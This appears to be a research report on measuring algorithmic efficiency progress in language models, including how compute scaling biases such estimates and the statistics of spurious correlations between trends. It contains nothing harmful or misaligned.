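| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The range is wide because k enters the calculation twice. A low k means that compute explains less of the gain, so the residual is larger. It also means that matching each point of the residual would have taken more compute. Epoch AI can't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a low slope and trusts that estimate less than the others, but had no strong reason to drop it.

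### Checking the six

Epoch AI also estimated the same number in several other ways. One, which does not use k, starts with the first model in a narrow band of capability and tracks the later models in that band that each used less compute than any before them. In the ten bands with enough models to fit a line, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The reverse check holds compute fixed and tracks capability, which rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. The median was about 0.4, somewhat more than the 0.3 from the main method.

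A trend estimated from only a few models can also be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, they would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year (own calculation).

The two remaining checks used more models but did not control for the recipe. Regressing capability on both compute and release date gave 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 0.22, and only 2.7× a year at the frontier of capability. Epoch AI expects this k to be too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes the effect of both.

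These checks use much the same models and scores, so they support one another less than five separate studies would. They rule out very few rates of efficiency progress between 2× and 50× a year, but a rate of 1×, meaning no progress, looks hard to defend.

Epoch AI also looked for benchmark-specific tuning. It sorted benchmarks released since 2024 by whether a leading developer had ever published a score on them, and fitted capabilities separately on each group. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report. The difference was not statistically significant, but at a k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling training compute (own calculation). The test also compares levels of capability rather than trends, and tuning would inflate the growth of efficiency only if developers did more of it over time.

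Another weakness of the regression is that it assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give reasons to doubt the assumption.

### Splitting the residual by developer

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest attempt to break the residual into parts. It uses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression models the log-odds of a correct answer using terms for compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model.

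A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. That gain is equivalent to using 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute, so shared methods became about 7.5 times as efficient. The midpoints of the two periods are roughly 19 months apart, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year (own calculation).

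The regression found less steady progress than that yearly rate suggests. The middle period's term was 0.70, almost the same as the last one's, which implies that the entire gain in shared efficiency had arrived by early 2024, although the errors are large enough to hide some later gain. The choice of models affects the estimate even more. The coefficients for large models from major developers give a gain of 51×, while those for small models from the same developers give 1.7× (own calculation). Part of the reason is the same problem that arose with Llama 3.1. The calculation divides by the slope on compute, which is 0.47 among the large models and 1.10 among the small ones, and a lower slope produces a larger gain.

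Efficiency also varies widely between developers. Relative to small developers, Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much from its compute and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from uncounted compute that went into the synthetic data for its Phi models. Even within one company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the ratio is 186, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

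They nonetheless find that compute was by far the largest contributor to progress at the frontier. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the remainder specific to the model subtracted 1.3.

A negative remainder that large could mean that GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model or that the compute figure is wrong. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 FLOP, which is based on an outsider's estimates of the model's size and training data. If the true figure were ten times lower and the regression stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 and the remainder would shrink to −0.5 (own calculation). Excluding every model with estimates from that source didn't change their broad conclusion, but it also removed most of the models in question.

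Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth seems to contradict this. Part of the conflict arises because Mertens and colleagues' data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. Outsiders may also have overestimated compute growth, which, for a given slope, would attribute too much progress to compute and too little to methods.

According to 凤凰网, McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. The regression estimates that Anthropic has 8.7 times the efficiency of a small developer and OpenAI 10.5 times (own calculation), but the errors are so wide that neither estimate reliably differs from 1, so the regression can't settle whether he is right.

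### Why catching up looks so much faster

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses nearly the same method as Epoch AI's capability bands. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it. For the median level, this amount fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gave a factor of about 60.

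Scher's estimate needn't contradict the 3× from Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining, over an earlier decade. Scher's includes score gains from post-training, and reasoning training raised scores a great deal. It also counts gains from letting models think for longer when answering as gains from training.

The bigger difference is that Scher measured catching up. A developer matching an existing model has advantages that the first developer lacked. It knows the target is reachable, may know roughly how the first developer reached it, and can often train on the existing model's answers. Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast in their data. Compute was the dominant factor at the frontier, but the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. The lowest figure is for Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting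 down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, so it seems to leave out most of the compute behind the model.

Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from an estimate of how quickly followers catch up, since followers will use existing models. Including them is right for estimating how soon a weaker or malicious developer could afford a given capability, but wrong for estimating how fast the frontier would move on a fixed budget.

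The way models are selected also inflates the estimated rate of progress. The first model in each series was included for being early, but later models were included because their estimated compute was low, and an estimate can be low by mistake. Suppose 20 later models all used as much compute as the first. With errors of the size that Epoch AI calls "confident", the lowest of the 20 estimates would be about 3.5 times too low on average, and with errors of the "likely" size, about 14 times too low (own calculation). A line drawn from the first model to the one with the lowest estimate would then show rapid progress where there was none. Scher used estimates of both grades and acknowledges that such noise is a major limitation.

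Most of the argument about the estimate has concerned the other end of the series. One critic held that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both companies are widely thought to have made up for mediocre methods with very large amounts of compute, so almost any later model of similar capability would look efficient by comparison. Grok 3 does start one of the series, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly an order of magnitude less compute, a gap too large to be explained by a week of progress in efficiency.

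When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that dropping two models still changed the average a lot and that the method remained unreliable. The method's estimates range from 1.15× to 30,000× a year depending on the capability level and choice of data, and they become absurd with the least certain compute estimates.

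Scher replied that Epoch AI's preferred method is no more reliable, because its k comes from only twelve models. Both criticisms are fair. The median is the better summary of Scher's results, since a single outlying series has little effect on it. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular level would fall 20× over a year, and the critic forecast about 13×, which is a small difference. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× for overall software progress, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×.

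### Dividing one trend by another

We can use these estimates to correct the earlier ratio of 20 ECI points per OOM, which came from dividing 14 points a year by 0.7 OOMs of training compute a year. If that ratio measured the effect of compute, training an otherwise identical model with ten times the compute would raise its score by 20 points.

But if better methods also raised efficiency 6× a year, they added another 0.78 OOMs, and effective compute grew 1.48 OOMs. The same 14 points are then about 9.5 points per OOM of effective compute (own calculation). An OOM of physical compute with unchanged methods adds exactly one OOM of effective compute, so 9.5, which is less than half the naive ratio, is also the better guess for the otherwise identical model.

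Uncertainty in the efficiency estimate makes this result uncertain too. It is 14 points per OOM if efficiency improves 2× a year and 5.8 if it improves 50× a year (own calculation).

The three trends also cover different periods. The ECI rate is measured from September 2024, the compute rate from 2020, and the efficiency rate mostly from models released between 2023 and 2025. The mismatch matters because, according to Epoch AI's essay, capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If compute grew only 2× a year after September 2024, the naive ratio would be 47 points per OOM and the corrected one 13. Using a different ECI rate has an equally large effect. Epoch AI's dashboard gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, which would make the corrected ratio 4.1 points per OOM if the other two trends were unchanged (own calculation).

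Changing the compute trend but leaving efficiency at 6× would be inconsistent, though, because efficiency is a residual. Judging by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the published ECI, one unit on the Rosetta Stone scale is about 24 ECI points, so a k of 0.168 corresponds to 9.2 ECI points per OOM. If compute grows 2× a year and the ECI rises 14 points, the same k implies that efficiency grew about 17× a year. The ratio then returns to 9.2 ECI points per OOM (own calculation).

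So the 9.5 is essentially k in different units, and its closeness to 9.2 doesn't confirm anything. The information about what compute does came from twelve Llama models trained with a fixed recipe, and dividing the industry's trends by one another didn't add to it.

### Better data or better models?

The parts of the residual are hard to separate by observing released models, because each developer changes its data and its model design together. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied them separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections range from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to Ultra-FineWeb (filtered text from a much larger part of the web). They trained models with combinations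 of recipe and text at several compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP.

The models had learned from different text, so their pretraining losses could not be compared. Patel and Han instead scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the newer model design as much as 3.7 times. The two effects hardly interacted. Adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so most of the gain from a better model design didn't depend on a particular dataset.

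If the gains multiply, they come to 44× over six years, or about 1.9× a year. Data accounts for 65 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale (own calculation). The annual rate is low compared with the 6× from the Rosetta Stone regression, but the experiment used no post-training, private data or distillation, and less than a millionth of a frontier model's compute.

Patel and Han give reasons not to apply the split to large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training data carefully, whereas a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model, because the developer runs out of text and has to repeat it. Much research on model design has also aimed at keeping very large training runs from failing. That work might save no compute at 10^19 FLOP but make a run of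 10^26 FLOP possible. Both points suggest that the data share is smaller at the frontier, but nobody has tested this at that scale.

The 3.7× also depends on the starting year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the figure leaves out the switch to that design in 2017 and 2018, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says made a huge difference. Some of the 12.0× may be closer to benchmark tuning than to a general improvement in data, because the newest collections use classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model's measured performance.

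Even with a smaller share for data, "algorithmic" is a poor name for the whole residual, which is why Epoch AI's essay uses "software progress" instead. The name affects forecasts because gains from different parts of the residual can run out at different times. Scraping the web stops helping once developers have all of it, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. Further gains from data then depend on synthetic text, which Patel and Han didn't test, or on buying new text from people who write it. An analyst can take spending on that new text out of the residual and count it as an input.

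## How compute growth gets into estimates of algorithmic progress

A single figure for algorithmic efficiency, such as the estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same performance, is accurate only if old and new methods improve in parallel as compute grows. If the new method gains more from scale, the saving depends on the size of the training run. A developer who only trains bigger models will then seem to be finding better methods.

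### When the gain depends on compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute an old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs to perform equally well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write this gain as a function f(C), where an old-method run with compute C performs as well as a new-method run with compute C ÷ f(C). An innovation is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C.

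Two power laws show when each case arises. As compute grows, a language model's pretraining loss falls towards a floor that no model can beat, and its distance from the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

old method: loss − floor = a × C^(−α)

new method: loss − floor = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives:

f(C) = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is one number. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing. Suppose α is 0.06, β is 0.08 and the two methods perform equally well at 10^14 FLOP (own calculation):

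| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 100× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 1,000× |

Even "the gain at 10^22 FLOP" is ambiguous here, because it depends on which method used that much compute. If the old method did, the gain is 100×. If the new method did, the old method would need 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 460×.

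Now suppose a developer adopts the new method once, never improves it, and trains a model with five times as much compute each year as the year before. Each model's gain over the old method is 1.7 times the previous model's gain (own calculation). An analyst would report 5× compute growth and 1.7× algorithmic progress as separate causes, but both factors would fall to 1 if compute stopped growing.

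Epoch AI acknowledges that better methods might change the slope in its capability regression, but left that case for future work.

### What the experiments measured and what they extrapolated

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. They measured how much compute each version of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and placing the normalisation step earlier by 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5 per cent.

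Multiplying these gains overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components at once, the results for each component predicted a combined gain of about 3.5×, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33×. Individual training runs gave 2.7×, so the 1.33× figure is uncertain. An old component may do badly in a new model partly because the rest of the model doesn't suit it.

Moving from an LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading design before the transformer) to a modern transformer gave a 7.9× efficiency gain at the same loss. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76×. The estimate to be explained is still about 290 times larger.

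They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, none larger than about 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. On these curves, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 6× for a transformer run of 10^15 FLOP and 15× for one of 10^16 (own calculation).

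The other scale-dependent innovation is a better division of compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, the guidance from 2020, put most extra compute into larger models, whereas Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, splits it more evenly. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's split would waste if the Chinchilla formula for loss were correct, rather than training models to compare the two. The resulting gain is 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 130× at 10^26 (the first and last figures are this report's own calculations). The last figure assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan scaling up to 10^26 FLOP without noticing that it had stopped working.

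| Result | Gain | Compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 7.9× | About 10^15 FLOP | Measured |
| Early-style to modern transformer | 1.33× | About 10^15 FLOP | Measured |
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Extrapolated |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Calculated from a published formula |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6× | Assumed equal at all scales | Small experiments and published estimates |
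| Product of the last three | about 3,360× | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Mostly extrapolated |

The total gain of 3,360× for a frontier-sized run in 2023 works out to about 2.1× a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated 2.8×. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The total and the 88 per cent are both extrapolated rather than measured. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might change with scale. Over that range, a small error in the exponents can also change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent up or down, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also warn that researchers have spent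 years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The finding that most refinements barely change the slope is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the extrapolation. It also has some outside support for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared several optimisers and found nearly identical exponents, about 0.029 to 0.030, in the larger-scale part of the curves.

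Mixture-of-experts may not be a scale-invariant innovation, though. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20× gain at 10^20 FLOP, with both gains growing with compute. The estimates differ, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2× is too low and the scale-dependent share is larger than they calculated.

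### A rate of progress needs a reference method

When methods improve at different rates as compute grows, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

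Both rates describe the same models, and neither reflects a new invention. The 63 per cent figure also depends on how fast compute grows. With the same fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer, compute growth of 5× a year would give an apparent efficiency gain of 87 per cent a year (own calculation). An analyst who saw this faster gain might credit researchers with new ideas when developers had only bought more chips.

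Holding compute fixed removes this effect. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 21,400× by 2025. Forethought used that version to calculate that the gain would have been only 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, which lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from the single switch to transformers, so even 13 months is a poor guide to how often researchers find something new.

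Fixing the performance target instead can err in the other direction and understate progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year (own calculation). Because GPT-2 was small by today's standards, this measure misses much of the benefit of any method that helps mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would have to include scale dependence.

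### The nanoGPT experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several innovations at two model sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. It used nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, and trained every model for 50,000 steps. Each innovation's gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

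Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates "compute-independent" innovations, which were expected to help at both model sizes, from "compute-dependent" ones, which were expected to help only in larger models. The classification draws on existing literature and covers methods that kept appearing across families of models. A full mixture-of-experts model was too expensive to test.

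| Innovation | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

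The first two methods made the smaller model less compute-efficient and left the larger model's efficiency roughly unchanged. This fits the prediction that they help only at large scale, but no run was large enough to show a benefit. The exact values also deserve little weight. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, so their gains should have been at least 1 by the stated definition.

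The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with scale, but in the opposite direction, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, small experiments would overstate the methods' value at the frontier. Two model sizes and short training runs can't establish a trend, but they show that an innovation can help at every size tested, but by different amounts.

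Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the transformer's gain from results in the paper that introduced it, which gives a rough check on the LSTM extrapolation. On translation tasks, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a rival that needed 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of more than 20×. A larger transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, performed about as well as a group of models that took 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 50×. At those compute levels, the curves from Gundlach and colleagues for the early-style transformer would predict gains of about 90× and 175× (own calculation). Lower measured gains are to be expected, because the rivals were the best systems of the time rather than plain LSTMs. Both the measured and the extrapolated gains grew with compute, but the extrapolated ones were several times too high to predict how much compute the transformer saved over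 its real competitors.

### Davidson's two calculations

The comparison with LSTMs spans more than a decade, but a company is more likely to compare this year's methods with last year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to find how much compute they would have needed to match the 2026 model.

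| | Read at 2026 compute | Read at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute needed with 2025 methods | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The methods are the same in both columns, so the extra factor of 1.33 comes from tripling the compute. On a logarithmic scale, that factor makes up 24 per cent of the 3.3× (own calculation).

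The company's effective compute, in units of its 2025 methods, rose tenfold in both readings. In the first, 3× comes from compute and 3.3× from methods. In the second, 2.5× comes from methods and 4× from compute, because tripling compute achieves more with the new methods than it would have with the old (own calculation). The first reading measures how much compute the new methods saved in the 2026 model, and the second measures what the same methods would have contributed if compute had not grown.

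Davidson asks that question because he is interested in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. To judge whether this could happen, forecasters look partly at how fast efficiency has grown relative to research effort. If they use the 3.3× figure, they include a gain that fixed hardware wouldn't provide.

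He still thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and compute grows little in that time. Suppose that in his example the new methods and the extra compute arrived evenly over the year, and each quarter the company compared its methods with the previous quarter's. Over the whole year, the two readings would differ by about 7 per cent instead of 33 per cent (own calculation). The comparison also excludes innovations that both sets of methods share, so a company that compares two transformers does not count the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM as new progress.

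This defence depends on updating the reference method as well as measuring often. A company that measured every quarter against its 2020 methods would still count the growing benefit of everything it had found since. Davidson is also guessing at how companies do the calculation. His argument is less reassuring about outsiders' estimates, which often draw on models released over several years.

### Would the new methods have appeared without more compute?

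In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho takes the opposing view, that scale dependence is a serious compute bottleneck. If most past efficiency gains came from scaling up a few innovations, existing forecasts overstate the contribution of research effort, and automated researchers with fixed compute might make much slower progress. Ho therefore thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely, though he doesn't rule it out. He also sees better data as a rival explanation for past gains, and it is unclear how much those gains depend on scale.

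Ho and Davidson disagree partly because they use different reference points. Ho's comparison starts from LSTMs, where scale accounts for most of the gain, while Davidson compares successive methods within one company, where scale may account for little. Davidson has the better argument about the arithmetic of recent progress. But his second calculation takes the 2026 methods as given, and the company found those methods while it was scaling up. If its compute had stayed at 10^25 FLOP, it might not have found them all.

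According to Forethought, this is because a scale-dependent method that barely outperforms a well-tuned alternative in a small experiment may outperform it by a wide margin in a large one, so larger runs make good ideas easier to recognise. In that case, even the 2.5× would overstate progress at fixed compute. Forethought adds that the same reasoning could imply faster progress in future. If each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile, many of them might still be undiscovered if a software intelligence explosion began after a large build-up of compute.

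The answer also affects proposals to cap the size of training runs. A cap becomes less effective as better methods let developers train more capable models without exceeding it. If much of the measured gain from those methods depends on growing compute, the cap should remain effective for longer than the usual estimates imply.

### What a developer would have to publish

In the simulations in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software-driven intelligence explosion occurred 49 per cent of the time, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in that outcome. Cunningham and colleagues rank the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies first among the unknowns that company data could resolve. But if a company published only a growth rate, readers couldn't tell how large the bias was, because they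 wouldn't know which compute and which reference method the company had used.

As Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out, the necessary data are inside the companies. Kaplan writes that they rarely share even pretraining loss, and the OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves follow successive models over time, so they combine larger runs with better methods. To separate the two, a developer would need to:

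1. Train models with last year's methods and this year's at several of the same compute levels, up to last year's largest run, and tune both sets of methods at every level.
2. Test all the models on the same unseen text and the same capability benchmarks.
3. Publish the gain at last year's largest compute and at this year's, together with the compute of each run and the uncertainty in the fitted curves.
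4. Repeat the comparison every few months, against both the previous methods and one fixed older set.

The size of the bias is the ratio of the two gains in the third step, which would be 1 if the curves were parallel. The second step needs benchmarks because pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that these gains depend strongly on scale, since developers can't reward a model's successes at a task until it sometimes succeeds. However, no published curve shows how the gains change with compute.

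In Davidson's example, the extra run with new methods at 10^25 FLOP would use a third as much compute as the 2026 model. Runs at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would together use only about 4 per cent of the 2026 model's compute (own calculation), but the developer would then have to extrapolate from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The developer could publish the gains and the compute without revealing how any of the methods work.

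These figures would not show whether the developer could have found its new methods without scaling up. To help answer that, it would also need to publish the size of the smallest experiment in which each new method clearly beat the one it replaced. If most of the methods showed a clear advantage at a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs, researchers with fixed hardware could probably have found them too. But if the advantage of most methods became clear only in runs close to the largest, the gain at last year's compute would overstate what research could have achieved at that scale.

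## Telling a causal link from two trends that both rise

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency rely on a figure for how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds. An analyst who takes that figure from industry-wide trends assumes that compute caused the rise in capability. A close fit between the two trends doesn't support that assumption, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes.

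### A near-perfect fit between unrelated series

If one quantity grows by a factor g each year and another by a factor h, the logarithm of each rises by a fixed amount every year. Plotting the second logarithm against the first therefore gives a straight line with slope log h ÷ log g, whatever the quantities are. If compute grows 5× a year and the number of padel courts grows 40 per cent a year, the slope is log 1.4 ÷ log 5, or 0.21. If that slope were an elasticity, one per cent more compute would bring 0.21 per cent more padel courts.

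Real growth is less regular. The invented figures below have the same average growth rates as before, but the rates vary from year to year.

| Year | Growth of compute | Growth of padel courts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25× | 1.6× |
| 2 | 4× | 1.6× |
| 3 | 6.25× | 1.225× |
| 4 | 4× | 1.225× |

If the pattern repeats for another four years, the analyst will have nine yearly totals for each series. Regressing the logarithm of courts on the logarithm of compute still gives a slope of 0.21, and the line accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. The slope is 23 times its standard error, and a ratio of about 2.4 would be enough to pass the usual significance test (own calculation).

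Comparing year-to-year changes instead gives a slope of exactly zero, because courts grew just as fast in the years when compute grew 4× as in the years when it grew 6.25×. If compute had driven the growth in courts with an elasticity of 0.21, courts would have grown by 47 per cent in the fast years and 34 per cent in the slow ones (own calculation).

This comparison works only because compute grew unevenly. Steadier growth would make the totals fit more closely but provide less evidence about causes. If compute had grown exactly 5× every year, for example, the analyst would have no fast and slow years to compare.

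Having few data points makes the problem worse. When Epoch AI used individual benchmarks to predict models' time horizons, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath explained 97 per cent of the variation, more than Epoch AI's own capability score did. But only about ten models had both a FrontierMath result and a time horizon, and Epoch AI warns that very high correlations are much easier to get with so few models.

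### Why the usual significance test fails

Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both tended to fall, and their correlation was 0.95. By the standard test, the odds against such a high correlation arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule noted that someone could attribute both declines to the progress of science, but he thought the correlation was meaningless.

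The test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. In a series that drifts slowly, this year's value is close to last year's, so 46 years of data contain much less information than 46 independent observations would.

Yule illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, the values furthest from the true one. Data on language models cover only a few years, in which almost everything about the industry grew.

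Half a century later, Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the test goes wrong. They generated pairs of independent random walks (series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step), each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The test gave a "significant" result for 76 per cent of the pairs, instead of the expected 5 per cent. They calculated that a slope would need to be about 11.2 times its standard error, rather than 2, to count as significant, a threshold that the padel court example would still pass.

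When Granger and Newbold compared changes instead of levels, the share of false findings fell to 8 per cent. They also described a warning sign for any regression over time, which is that a line that is too high one year is more likely than usual to be too high the next. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures this, is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and close to 0 when each error resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 for the levels of the random walks and 2.00 for the changes.

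They give a real example from Britain, in which a regression of consumption on the money stock and one category of spending, for 1947 to 1962, explained 99 per cent of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its changes.

More years of data don't necessarily help. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) reports that Yule's simulations suggested that for some drifting series the measured correlation does not converge to a fixed value, even when the series are independent. The problem isn't limited to random walks. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2008) lists steady trends and trends with breaks among the kinds of series that produce it.

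Granger and Newbold suggested fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, rather than relying on changes alone. One reason to keep the levels is that some effects are slow. If a new data centre takes two years to improve a developer's models, comparing compute and capability growth within the same year could miss the effect.

### Shared denominators survive the comparison of changes

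Comparing changes removes a shared trend, but it doesn't remove the problem that Pearson identified in ratios. For example, an analyst might compare revenue per employee with compute per employee at an AI company. Staff growth lowers the yearly change in both ratios. Even if revenue, compute and staff grow independently, the yearly changes in the two ratios have a correlation of 0.5 when the three growth rates are equally variable (own calculation).

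The statistician Jerzy Neyman invented data to show how dividing two quantities by the same third quantity can lead to absurd conclusions. *Neyman's Stork data* lists the numbers of storks, babies and women in 54 counties. Dividing both storks and babies by the number of women makes it look as if storks bring babies.

Raw totals can also mislead, because they will be spuriously correlated if the ratios are independent, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. Large AI companies have more revenue and more compute than small ones, so the totals would rise together even if compute per employee were unrelated to revenue per employee.

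Kronmal recommends keeping ratios out of regressions altogether. He was concerned with analysts who want the effect of x on y with z held fixed, but regress y ÷ z on x. It is better to enter z as a separate variable. For the AI company, that means regressing the logarithm of revenue on the logarithms of compute and staff, and estimating the effect of staff from the data.

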